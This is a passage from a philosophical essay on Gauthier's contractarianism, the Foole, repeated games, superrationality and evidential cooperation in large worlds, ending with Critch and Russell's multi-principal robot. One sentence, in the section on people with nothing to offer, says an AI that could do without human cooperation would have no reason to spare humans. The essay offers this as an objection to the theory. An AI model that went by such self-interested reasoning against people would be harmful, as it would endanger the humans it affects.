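If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must be more than 3 times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to a straightforward maximiser. If only a tenth are, the ratio must be above 11. The threshold also depends on the gain from cooperating. If mutual cooperation were worth 1/2 instead of 2/3, the ratio would have to be above 6 in an evenly split population.

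Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. When half the population are constrained maximisers, they expect a utility of 0.43, compared with 0.40 for straightforward maximisers. When only a tenth are, they expect 0.30 and straightforward maximisers expect 0.35. The two types do equally well when constrained maximisers make up a third of the population. Below that, anyone who switches to constrained maximisation alone will be worse off, so a group of straightforward maximisers may never switch, even though they would all do better if they switched together.

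This seriously limits an argument that is supposed to move any rational person. Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that the calculation applies only to a single person who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are choosing their dispositions too, the newcomer can't take *r* as given. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds that people must be able to detect dispositions and also know how well others can detect them, know that the others know this, and so on.

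### Pretending to cooperate

The Foole might decide to fake the right disposition. Gauthier conceded that this could sometimes be the best policy, but doubted that it always is. Others may see through the pretence, and keeping it up may be too great a strain. Because cooperation is valuable, people also have good reason to get better at spotting cheats and showing their own honesty.

This reply is plausible for most people most of the time. But it makes the reason to be honest depend on how easily one can fool others. In the population where half are constrained maximisers, a swindler who can fool half of those maximisers expects a utility of 0.5 from cheating and only 0.43 from reforming.

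Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use a related idea to explain why people in experiments often cooperate when defecting would earn them more money. The players in their model believe that others may detect an intention to defect. This belief could well explain why people cooperate, but someone who knows that nobody will notice would not have this reason to cooperate.

Detecting cheats also helps little if nobody can exclude them. Gauthier himself described a community of ten in which anyone can pay $5 for something that gives every member $1. If everyone pays, each gains $5. If only eight pay, they gain $3 each and the other two gain $8 each. The eight may know who the free-riders are, but they would lose their own $3 gains if they all stopped paying. A free-rider who started paying would gain $4 instead of $8, so in this case even perfect transparency gives free-riders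 no reason to change.

Uzan-Milofsky makes the same objection with an example from sport. An athlete who suspects that one rival is taking steroids can't take them against that rival and stay clean against everyone else. Ships that never pay for a lighthouse can still see its light. Uzan-Milofsky concludes that Gauthier would need a system for excluding cheats, which might cost at least as much as the enforcement he wanted to do without.

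Eroğlu (2026), in *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization*, suggests that it can be rational to build the lighthouse before any agreement, and that those who benefit then have an obligation to reciprocate. This would help start cooperation among people who are already willing to return a benefit, but the Foole would use the light without reciprocating.

### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

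Even if a disposition to cooperate is worth having, acting on it may still be irrational. Suppose someone pays you a million dollars to take a pill that will make you give away your shoes whenever it rains. Taking the pill could be a very good decision, but it doesn't follow that giving away your shoes is rational, especially once you have the money. Similarly, the Foole could agree that it was worth becoming a cooperator, and then look for a way to stop being one after the other side has kept its promise.

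Gauthier replied that an egoist who chooses to become a cooperator gives up egoism. The choice is "the egoist's last act as an egoist". He thought rational people can reflect on the standard they use to make decisions and replace it if another would serve them better. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen connects this with his own principle that a rational person can settle on a plan and then stick to it.

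Cooperation differs from the pill in an important way: the donor pays you for taking the pill, whatever happens when it rains, whereas a partner who can read your character cooperates because you really will keep your promise. You can't get the benefit of cooperation without being someone who will keep the promise even at a loss to yourself. This makes it reasonable to want to be trustworthy, but I don't think it shows that the Foole is mistaken to break a promise after receiving everything the other side had to give. To show that, Gauthier has to change the definition of rational action, but the 1979 article had promised to use nothing beyond the maximisation of expected utility.

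The agreement is also imaginary. People may have good reason to keep promises they made, but nobody made this one. If it were enough that you would have agreed in some situation, you would have to give away your shoes just because you would have traded them to a generous donor, even if you never met one. Gauthier later replied that although we can't hold the bargaining session, following its likely results brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That will appeal to people who value voluntary association, but a self-interested person need not value it.

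### Gauthier's revisions

By 1993, according to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier had abandoned several key points of the book, although he still believed in the project. He decided that the theory should start with an assurance game rather than the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each person wants to cooperate as long as the other does, so the problem is trust. This makes compliance much easier to defend, but it leaves out the Foole, who would rather cheat even when the other side is certain to cooperate.

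Gauthier also changed his bargaining rule. He stopped framing it in terms of concessions, and in 2013 he defended maximin proportionate gain, which still compares people's gains with the most they could have gained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if some members of a group reapply this rule to their combined share, they may divide it differently and so reopen the agreement, which cannot happen under Nash's rule. However, Nash's rule can leave someone worse off merely because new options appear that are better for them, and Gauthier's cannot. The encyclopedia finds no rule clearly best, and notes that choosing among them commits a theorist to judgements about what matters in a social contract. If so, Gauthier could not have derived the content of morality from rationality alone, whichever rule he chose.

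### Punishing cheats in repeated games

Hobbes and Hume had a simpler answer to the Foole that doesn't require a new theory of rationality. People who break agreements get a bad reputation, and others then refuse to deal with them. The economist Robert Sugden turned this into an exact strategy: cooperate with innocent partners and cheat guilty ones, where the guilty are those who have cheated an innocent partner before.

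Suppose that everyone else follows this strategy in a series of prisoner's dilemmas with the soldiers' utilities. Someone who cheats an innocent partner gains 1 in that round (3 instead of 2) but loses 1 in every later round (1 instead of 2). Cheating therefore lowers their expected total utility if they can expect more than one further round, which is the case if the chance of another round is always above one half.

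Gauthier thought that any system of external constraints would be wasteful because enforcement uses resources. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* argues that a threat uses none if it works, since nobody has to carry it out. But people have to know who is guilty, which gets harder as a community grows. Threatening punishment therefore depends on detecting past actions, just as constrained maximisation depends on detecting character. Hume's knave would escape punishment because he cheats only when nobody will find out.

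Cooperation can also collapse if everybody knows when their interaction will end. In a series of exactly 100 prisoner's dilemmas, players have nothing to lose by cheating in the last round. Both can foresee this, so a threat to cheat in round 100 can't deter anyone in round 99, and so on back to the first. People rarely know which encounter will be their last, so this problem matters less in practice. The argument also doesn't apply to games with several bad equilibria, because players can then threaten to move from a bad one to a worse one.

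The main weakness of the repeated-games answer is that it supports far too many arrangements. Constant cheating can last, because no one does better by cooperating alone. So can a lopsided arrangement in which one partner always cooperates and the other may cheat every third round. The exploited partner averages about 1.33 per round and the other about 2.33, and both prefer this to constant cheating, which gives each of them 1. If the relationship is likely to continue for long enough, the threat of a return to constant cheating can keep the exploited partner cooperating. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem.

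One could combine the two approaches, using Gauthier's principle to choose an arrangement and repeated dealings to enforce it. This would avoid his disputed claims about dispositions. But repeated dealings could enforce an unfair arrangement just as well, so the case for a fair one would depend entirely on the arguments for his principle and the proviso.

### People with nothing to offer

Even if all these arguments succeeded, the theory would protect people only as far as others benefit from cooperating with them. Suppose a farmer could gain 2 by trading with a neighbour, or 3 by driving her off her land and leaving her to starve. He does better without an agreement, so he has no reason to make one, and he breaks no agreement by taking her land. If she falls ill and can offer him only 1, he does better by taking the land even if he gains only 1.1 from it. The theory now protects her less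 because she is less useful to him, although she would suffer just as much.

The proviso doesn't protect her, because Gauthier defended it as a condition for winning other people's willing cooperation, and the farmer doesn't need hers. The Green People on their ruined island are in the same position. The Purples have nothing to gain from the Greens except their land, so the benefits of cooperation give them no reason to accept the proviso.

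Gauthier knew the problem was old. Hume had written that justice would not apply between humans and rational creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment. By Gauthier's account, Hume thought that animals, American Indians facing Europeans, and women in many nations were in this position. Hobbes and Rawls avoided this conclusion by assuming equality at the start, but Gauthier's theory does not. It also has difficulty with future generations, who can do nothing for us, and with people whose disabilities prevent them from contributing. Conversely, a machine with no feelings would count fully if it had enough to offer. An AI that could do without human cooperation would have no more reason to spare humans than the Purples have to spare the Greens.

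Gauthier hoped that people who take part in a fair society would come to care about one another. They often do, but he had already said that it would be wrong to exterminate the Greens even if the Purples felt nothing for them. Another reply is that agreement explains only part of morality, as Scanlon says of his own theory. This is sensible, but protection for the weak then needs a basis other than rational self-interest.

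The hundred men ranked by strength, who could not agree to ban theft, show that the problem isn't limited to people at the very bottom. A god enforces their agreements, so compliance is guaranteed. The Slate Star Codex post also considers a much more modest rule, which forbids only acts that hurt the victim a hundred times as much as they help the attacker. If everyone obeyed this rule, every man except Mr. 100 would benefit. Without it, even Mr. 99, who wins 99% of his encounters, gains only 99 from such acts for every 100 he loses.

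But Mr. 100 gains nothing by signing, and he is the only man Mr. 99 has to fear, so Mr. 99 refuses too. As with the ban on theft, the same reasoning applies to each weaker man down to Mr. 2, so even he won't promise to stop breaking Mr. 1's ribs for a trivial benefit. The post speculates that superrationality (cooperation between agents who expect each other to reason alike) might solve this problem, but doesn't say how.

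The post leaves out that Gauthier's bargainers can pay each other. Suppose that both care only about money, and that an attack would gain Mr. 100 $1 and cost Mr. 1 $100. Both would be better off if Mr. 1 instead paid Mr. 100 any amount between $1 and $100 not to attack. If bargaining starts from the attack, minimax relative concession sets the payment at $50.50. This prevents the attack, but Mr. 1 is paying protection money. The proviso would rule out the payment by starting from a world without the attack, but then Mr. 100 would have no reason to sign.

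The post suggests making fights less predictable. If a man's chance of winning were his number divided by the sum of both men's numbers, Mr. 100 would lose about 31% of his fights. He would then benefit from a universal ban on any act in which the victim loses more than about 2.3 times what the attacker gains. Everyone weaker would benefit even more, so all hundred men could sign, provided the ban took effect only if they all did. The weaker men could also form coalitions against the strongest, but strong men can form coalitions too, and may use them to oppress the weak more thoroughly.

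## Cooperation between agents who never interact

Gauthier's answer to the Foole requires people to recognise each other's dispositions, and Sugden's requires them to know who has cheated before. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a reason to cooperate that requires neither. In a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, he argued that people who reason alike will probably reach the same decision, so each should choose whatever would be best if they all chose it. He called this superrationality.

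Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains the idea with a simplified version of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people who can't communicate must each cooperate or defect. Anyone who cooperates gives $2 to each of the other nineteen, and anyone who defects gets $5. Whatever the others do, each person earns $5 more by defecting. But they each get $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

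Suppose that the other nineteen players are exact copies of you, in exactly the same situation. They will do whatever you do, so you will get either $38 or $5, and cooperating looks like the better choice. The argument also works if the others are merely similar to you, and each is somewhat more likely to cooperate if you do. Each percentage point of difference in that likelihood adds 38 cents to your expected winnings, so cooperating is worth giving up the $5 if the difference is more than about 13 points.

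When Hofstadter tried a similar game on twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the six had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to appear in print as a defector. Oesterheld also cites experiments with the prisoner's dilemma in which 97% of participants defected after learning that the other player had defected, and 84% after learning that the other had cooperated. When they didn't know the other player's choice, only 63% defected. Some of them may have treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's, which makes sense only while the other's choice is unknown, though the usual explanation is that they were irrational.

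Because superrationality depends on this ignorance, it offers only a limited answer to the Foole. Once the other side has kept its promise, the Foole's choice is no longer evidence about what that side will do.

### Three decision theories

Suppose the two soldiers at the mountain pass are near-copies who make the same choice with probability *p*. A soldier who stays gets 2 if the other stays too and 0 otherwise, for an expected utility of 2*p*. A soldier who flees gets 1 if the other also flees and 3 otherwise, for an expected utility of *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*. Staying has the higher expected utility if *p* is greater than 3/4.

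This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by how well things will probably go if the agent takes it, taking into account what the action reveals about other people. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. One soldier's choice has no effect on the other's, so the chance that the other stays is the same either way, and fleeing is always better by 1. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

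Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that may be running in several places. If two soldiers run the same procedure, it can't output "stay" for one and "flee" for the other, so it should output "stay" for both. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a Q&A on applying these ideas to distant agents, notes that the theory lacks a clear formal statement. It is therefore uncertain how far the argument extends from exact copies to people who only think alike.

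Evidential and functional decision theory can disagree when a correlation does not come from similar reasoning. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene makes people more likely to chew gum and more likely to die of throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum and 99% of those who don't die of abscesses. Among people without it, 8% and 11% do. Chewing gum lowers the risk in both groups, but it is a sign of having the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it. Functional decision theory recommends chewing gum, because the gene is not a copy of anyone's decision procedure. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that the gene works by making people want gum, so someone who has already noticed the desire learns nothing more about their genes by acting on it.

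Arif Ahmed gives an example that is awkward for causal decision theory. You must choose between two bets on whether the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if it was and loses $1 if it wasn't. Bet 2 wins $1 if it was and loses $10 if it wasn't. Bet 1 pays better in both cases and you can't change the past, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. But everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

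Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. In a survey published in 2014, about 30% of respondents sided with causal decision theory on Newcomb's problem and about 20% sided against it. Newcomb's problem has nearly the same structure as the dilemma against a copy, so deriving ethics from superrationality starts from a premise that many experts reject.

The philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues have argued that people who are unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is right should often act on the evidential theory. If that theory is right, your choice is evidence about a huge number of similar choices elsewhere, so the stakes are much higher than if causal decision theory is right. But this argument requires a common scale for the stakes under the two theories, which raises the same difficulty as comparing Ann's utility with Bob's.

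### Four premises about distant agents

Superrationality probably matters little in everyday life. People know a good deal about each other, meet repeatedly and care about their reputations, and these ordinary reasons to cooperate are usually stronger than the evidence that their own choices provide. Oesterheld therefore applied the idea to agents so far away that they and we can never affect each other. The proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, and it rests on four premises:

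- The universe is so large, or there are so many universes, that it contains a vast number of civilisations beyond our reach.
- Some of the agents in them reason much as we do but want different things.
- When these agents decide whether to cooperate, their choices are correlated with ours.
- Agents can sometimes do a lot for each other's values at little cost to their own.

Many theories in physics imply a universe of the required size, and some imply an infinite one. In an infinite universe, however, it is hard to compare total gains. If infinitely many copies of you each gain a dollar, the total is infinite, and it is no larger if they each gain two. According to the collection of questions and answers, infinite totals are a problem for everyone who cares about consequences in such a universe, whether or not they accept ECL.

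In support of the second premise, Oesterheld argues that a decision theory can be used to pursue any set of values. Suppose the players in the twenty-person game are sadists who win hours of torturing a slave rather than dollars. If they reason alike, superrationality implies that they should cooperate, just as it does for people who play for money. Accepting superrationality therefore doesn't require any particular view of what is good.

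The third premise doesn't require a strong correlation. Suppose that 99.99% of distant agents have never considered superrationality and their choices are unrelated to ours. If the remaining 0.01% number a billion, and each is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do, then our cooperation is evidence that 10 million more of them cooperate. Learning that one agent cooperates would normally make us think that cooperation is more common than we had assumed, so any agents who do the opposite of what we do probably don't cancel out this effect.

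An example illustrates the fourth premise. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where hardly any is left. This person could reduce it slightly further, which would be worth 1 to people with the same goal, or help create a happy society full of art and science, which would be worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. In another universe, someone who loves art lives in a world that has plenty of it but also a great deal of suffering that would be easy to relieve. Both would gain if each served the other's values.

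Such cooperation only works for agents who care about places they will never see. We can do nothing for a distant alien who just wants to eat ice cream. But if an alien wants green triangles to exist everywhere, we could make some here.

### From self-interest to a common goal

To see how much ECL might require of people, suppose that all agents' choices are perfectly correlated. Each can either gain *b* for their own values or produce a gain of *c* for another agent picked at random. If they all serve their own values, each gets *b*, whereas if they all help others, each is helped by one other agent on average and has an expected gain of *c*. So everyone should help others whenever *c* is greater than *b*, giving their own values no priority even though they started out caring only about those values.

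Oesterheld argues that the same holds in less symmetrical cases. Suppose two agents cooperate but still give their own values a little extra weight, and each must choose between a gain of *x* for themselves and a slightly larger gain for the other. Both will help themselves, and both will end up with less than they could have had. They could keep improving the deal by reducing this extra weight until neither favoured their own values. If the resulting compromise also respects unanimous preferences, Harsanyi's theorem implies that it is a weighted sum of utilities. Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperators should maximize the same impartially weighted sum.

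This looks very much like utilitarianism, and some people have read it as a solution to ethics. One advocate wrote that fairly weak assumptions about the universe lead to a single optimal system of ethics, which is the compromise among all agents who cooperate in this way. Anyone who departs from this compromise loses some of the gains from cooperation.

The argument does have two advantages over Gauthier's. ECL gives agents a reason to do their part even though nobody will ever check, and it doesn't require the people they help to be useful to them. Suppose the Purple People care about what happens in distant worlds. Agents much like the Purples may be at someone else's mercy there, just as the Greens are at the mercy of the Purples. By sparing the Greens, the Purples would gain evidence that those distant agents will be spared too. But this reason applies only if the Greens are superrational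 themselves, or if other cooperators care about them.

The argument doesn't determine the weights. Range normalisation can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a deal, so Oesterheld would prefer weights that let every agent gain equally from the compromise. He admits that this again involves comparing utilities between agents, and he leaves the exact rule open.

### Which compromise?

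Treutlein models this problem and gives an example that we can adapt to Ann and Bob. Suppose they now live in different universes, each with their own AI. Ann has 10 hours of AI time and Bob has 5, and both care about what gets done in both universes. Every hour spent on Ann's projects is worth 1 to her. Bob's returns diminish separately in each universe, so *h* hours of work on his projects in one universe are worth √(2*h*) to him.

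If both serve only themselves, Ann gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. This wastes an opportunity, because Bob's fifth hour in his own universe does much less for him than a first hour in Ann's would. Both would be better off if each spent 2 hours on Bob's projects and the rest on Ann's:

| Hours on Bob's projects | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Weight on Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 0, Bob 5 (no cooperation) | 10 | 3.16 | – |
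| 1.25 each | 12.5 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.85 each | 11.3 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 2 each | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 2.5 each | 10 | 4.47 | 2.24 |

The last column gives the weight on Bob's utility at which that division maximizes the weighted sum, with Ann's weight set to 1. Treutlein proves that the outcome can be efficient only if all cooperators maximize the same weighted sum. If Ann and Bob used different weights, Ann might be able to produce 3 more for Bob by giving up 1 of her own utility, while Bob could produce 2 for Ann by giving up 2 of his. If both did so, each would gain 1. Such opportunities disappear only when both trade one person's utility for the other's at the same rate, as they do when they use the same weights.

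But any weight between 1.58 and 2.24 leaves both at least as well off as without cooperation, so the proof doesn't determine which weight they should use. Ann and Bob can't bargain, but Treutlein thinks bargaining theory can still help, because Nash's solution might serve as a Schelling point, an outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If the starting point is that both serve themselves, Nash's solution is for each of them to spend about 1.85 hours on Bob's projects. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives nearly the same answer here, but the two rules often give different answers, and neither Ann nor Bob can ask which one the other is using.

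Evidential reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which every action an agent might take has the highest expected utility, given what the agent would expect the others to do if it took that action. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an example, if each player expects cooperation after cooperating and defection after defecting. Treutlein proves that, in this model, any outcome that improves on an ordinary equilibrium without making anyone worse off is also a dependency equilibrium. Ann should spend 1.85 hours if she expects Bob to spend 1.85 hours when she does and to serve only himself otherwise. But she should spend 2 hours if that is the amount she expects him to match. ECL therefore supports far too many arrangements, just as repeated games do.

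Groups of agents may also do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only among themselves. Treutlein shows that this sometimes makes Nash's solution unstable. Whether any stable compromise exists depends on what the agents outside a breakaway group would do. If each agent's utility is the sum of separate contributions from each universe, a stable compromise always exists, provided that groups expect the outsiders to respond with whichever of the outsiders' own efficient plans is worst for the group. If the outsiders would instead go back to serving themselves, there may be no stable compromise.

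Cooperation between two agents can hurt a third. Suppose two civilisations each agree to build something that the other likes and a third detests. The third is then worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A compromise that gives the third at least what it would have had without any cooperation may offer the other two less than they can get by cooperating only with each other.

### Shrinking gains

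Even a stable compromise may not be worth much if agents expect most of the others to share their own values. Take two kinds of agents with different values and equal resources. In each universe, the returns on both kinds of values are the square root of what the agent there spends on them. The two kinds are in mirror-image positions, so Nash's solution has them spend the same share on each other. The table shows how this share, and the gain over no cooperation, depend on how many of the other agents each kind expects to have the other values:

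| Expected share of agents with the other values | Resources spent on the other values | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Both kinds of agent can expect to be in the majority, because each may treat its own existence as evidence that its values are common. When an agent gives something up for the other kind, all agents with the same values do so too, so the more of them it expects there to be, the more its values seem to lose from the compromise. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a term from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, because agents expect both fewer potential helpers and less help from each. If returns are logarithmic, the first few resources spent on a set of values do more good than later ones, and the gains from compromise shrink more slowly.

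### Correlated with whom?

This sensitivity matters because only agents whose choices are correlated with ours count. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that our choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share our values than with those of other agents. If 99% of our correlated influence is on agents who want what we want, the model above gives a gain of 0.005%, which is hardly worth the effort of working out what the rest want.

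Jim makes a similar case in more detail in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. When two agents reach the same decision by the same reasoning, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as similar genes or experiences, which would also tend to give them similar values. Jim's analogy is that two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. A person's decisions after lunch are probably more correlated with their own decisions before lunch than with those of a superrational stranger from another galaxy.

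The correlation may also be fragile. Jim describes how someone might think carefully on an ambitious day about whether another agent's choice is correlated with their own, but dismiss the possibility and defect on a lazy day. If a mood can break the correlation between two versions of the same person, accepting the same decision theory is unlikely to be enough to correlate strangers' choices. In an online discussion of ECL, one participant fully accepted superrationality but said they would still defect against someone else who accepted it, because they didn't believe the two of them were correlated.

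Oesterheld considered a version of this objection in 2017 and replied that the same decision theory is compatible with very different values. That is true, but it shows only that agents with other values could be correlated with us. A huge universe doesn't settle the question either, because it contains more agents who share our values as well as more who don't.

The best reply is that many weak correlations could outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose a thousand agents share your values and always choose as you do, while a million others have different values and are 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if you do. If you cooperate, you should expect a thousand more agents who share your values to cooperate, and ten thousand more who don't. Most of the correlated influence is then on agents with other values, and the gains could be large. But nobody has a good way to estimate these numbers,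 so the case for acting on ECL depends on guessing them.

### Values we know nothing about

Agents who want to help others also have to know what those others value. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so leaving out a single one could ruin an otherwise good future. In his example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one wonderful experience forever. If the values of distant agents are equally fragile, a well-meant attempt to promote them could be worthless to everyone.

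Oesterheld thinks this goes too far, since a repetitive but happy world is still much better than one full of suffering. The effect of a wrong guess about distant agents' values also depends on how those values are distributed. If they form a few tight clusters with nothing in between, a slightly wrong guess helps nobody, but if they are spread more evenly, it still helps some agents, though not the ones we had in mind. Some actions require hardly any guessing, such as making sure that future AIs, which may understand distant values better, can cooperate in this way.

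Oesterheld also argues that uncertainty doesn't justify falling back on our own values, because we don't know how common those are in the universe either, and the variety of values on Earth suggests that ours aren't special. But if, as Jim argues, the agents correlated with us mostly resemble us, we do have some reason to think that our own values are well represented among them.

### One compromise or many?

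If different agents' choices are correlated with those of different groups, there may be no single compromise for everyone. Ann's best compromise would include the values of the agents who choose as she does, and Bob's would include the values of a different group. A commenter responded to the claim that ECL yields one optimal system of ethics by pointing out that each person could then at most solve ethics for themselves.

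A related problem is that distant agents have different options, so it is unclear which of their actions count as cooperating. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that most agents could at least make the same general commitment to do their best for the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. This would make up for the differences in their options, but the compromise would still differ between agents because each cooperates with a different group.

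The AI researcher Andrew Critch has suggested that distant civilisations should look for norms that agents everywhere could broadly agree on, instead of making separate deals. He calls these norms "acausal normalcy" and thinks moral philosophers have long been looking for something like them. Much of the earlier discussion concerned "acausal trade", in which two distant civilisations simulate each other and exchange favours. Critch argues that simulation is inefficient, since civilisations can reason about each other directly.

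Critch's main example is respect for boundaries. Cells have membranes, people have skin, families have fences and countries have borders, and in each case it seems important to get consent before crossing. By the same norm, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth. Such a norm is easier to guess than the detailed values of a distant species. But Critch leaves for later the argument that civilisations would converge on it, and he doubts that the norms are compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically. The norms also settle far fewer questions than a weighted sum of utilities would. For example, Ann and Bob couldn't use a norm of asking for consent to decide how to divide an AI that belongs to neither of them.

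Differences in power may be a further obstacle. One reader of Critch's proposal noted that a civilisation that knew it was the most powerful anywhere would have little to gain from such norms. In practice, no civilisation could be sure of this, so even a powerful one would have some reason to be careful. The reader still suspected that, despite this uncertainty, the interests of more powerful civilisations would end up counting for more.

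### Morality or strategy?

Dai, who described the two AIs that could not agree to merge, distinguishes between morality as what one should value and morality as cooperation and compromise. ECL belongs to the second kind because it takes each agent's values as given and looks for the policy that best serves them.

The philosopher and computer scientist Gary Drescher argues that superrational cooperation is the basis of morality and that it provides a way to derive "ought" from "is". Oesterheld disagrees, although they accept much the same decision theory. An egoist in sixteenth-century Spain had good reason to behave like a devout Catholic, but behaving that way wouldn't have amounted to deriving Catholic morality from self-interest. Similarly, agents who adopt a common goal because it serves their own goals haven't learned that they ought to care about anything new.

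The two kinds of morality also protect different people. Superrationality gives agents a reason to help only those whose cooperation is correlated with their own. It therefore doesn't protect young children, animals, or a philosopher who accepts causal decision theory and would defect even against a copy. If other cooperators care about them, the compromise counts that concern, but it counts the wishes of cooperators who enjoy cruelty in the same way, so the total amount of torture increases if the sadists in the twenty-person game cooperate.

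ECL might lead self-interested agents closer to impartiality. Oesterheld describes two people who will soon share a cake machine. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite tastes. The machine will make only one flavour, but they don't yet know which. Each will be able to send either one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other. Suppose the two flavours are equally likely and a cake of the less preferred flavour gives a utility of 1. Each can then expect a utility of 1.5 if both keep their own cake, or 2.2 if they agree to send all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more.

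Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The plan now gives the strawberry lover nothing, although keeping one cake would be worth 1. Oesterheld thinks the strawberry lover should stick to the plan, because rational agents should act as they would have committed to act before they had the information. Decision theorists call this being "updateless". An updateless king might stop oppressing his subjects, since he would have agreed to do so before he knew he would be king. The veil of ignorance would then be part of rationality rather than a moral assumption.

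But the king knows which position he has, and it is hard to see why he should care about the ones he might have had. DiGiovanni cares only about the real world, and finds no independent reason to accept a rule that makes people act as if they also cared about worlds that don't exist. An updateless agent does better on average across everything that might have happened. People dispute whether someone who already knows what did happen should use that average, as much as they dispute the veil of ignorance itself.

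Valuing others and cooperating with them can lead to the same behavior for a long time. Suppose two AIs both leave distant star systems untouched so that new species can evolve there. One does so because it expects similar agents to show the same restraint, and the other because it cares about those species. If both learned that no distant agent's choices were correlated with theirs, only the AI that cared about the species would still have a reason to leave the star systems untouched.

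## Combining people who disagree about facts

People who want to cooperate may disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem doesn't cover disagreements about facts, because it assumes that everyone accepts the same odds for each gamble. In the proof with fruit, Ann, Bob and society all gave the coin a 50% chance of landing heads. But real disputes are often about the odds. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views on how to achieve them.

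### Why the theorem needs shared odds

Suppose Ann is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow and Bob is 90% sure it won't. Under one plan, Ann gets a banana if it rains and a coconut otherwise, while Bob gets a coconut either way. Ann finds this as good as a lottery that everyone agrees gives her a 90% chance of a banana and a coconut otherwise. Bob is indifferent because he gets a coconut in both cases. By the Pareto principle, society must be indifferent too. If society maximizes expected utility and gives Ann's utility any weight, it has to put the chance of rain at 90%. By the same argument with a banana for Bob, society has to put it at 10% if it gives his utility any weight. It can't do both, so it has to give no weight to the utility of either Ann or Bob.

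Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved another in 1995. Anyone who wants to count everybody's preferences must therefore give up either the Pareto principle or the idea that society chooses like a single rational person with one set of beliefs.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell (2017) keep the Pareto principle in *Servant of Many Masters*. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

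If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. They could instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. If Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, each expects 90% of 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet to the even split. If they were only 60% sure, each would expect 18 from the bet and they would rather share.

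A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out the bet. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Once the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice is worth 30*r*, giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − *r*), and cutting it in half is worth 20. So whatever the colour, Bob gets everything if *r* is below 1/3, they share if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Alice gets everything if *r* is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 the robot could use the colour to break the tie between sharing and giving Bob everything, but Alice would still never get more than half. At exactly 2/3 the same is true of Bob, so no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

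Critch and Russell proved what a robot has to do instead. They call the people it acts for its principals, and they call a policy Pareto-optimal if the Pareto principle ranks no other policy above it when each principal judges by their own beliefs. With two principals, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ such that the agent always chooses the action that maximizes

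*w*₁ × *P*₁(*o*) × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*o*) × *E*₂.

Here *o* is everything the agent has observed so far. *P*₁(*o*) is the probability the first principal's original beliefs gave to those observations, given what the agent did, and *E*₁ is the utility this principal would now expect from the action. The agent therefore uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal, and multiplies each principal's weight by how well their original beliefs predicted the observations.

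Suppose that Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so we can rescale them to 0.9 and 0.1. The robot then compares these totals:

| Robot's choice | Weighted sum if the cake is red | Weighted sum if the cake is green |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 27 | 3 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
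| All to Bob | 3 | 27 |

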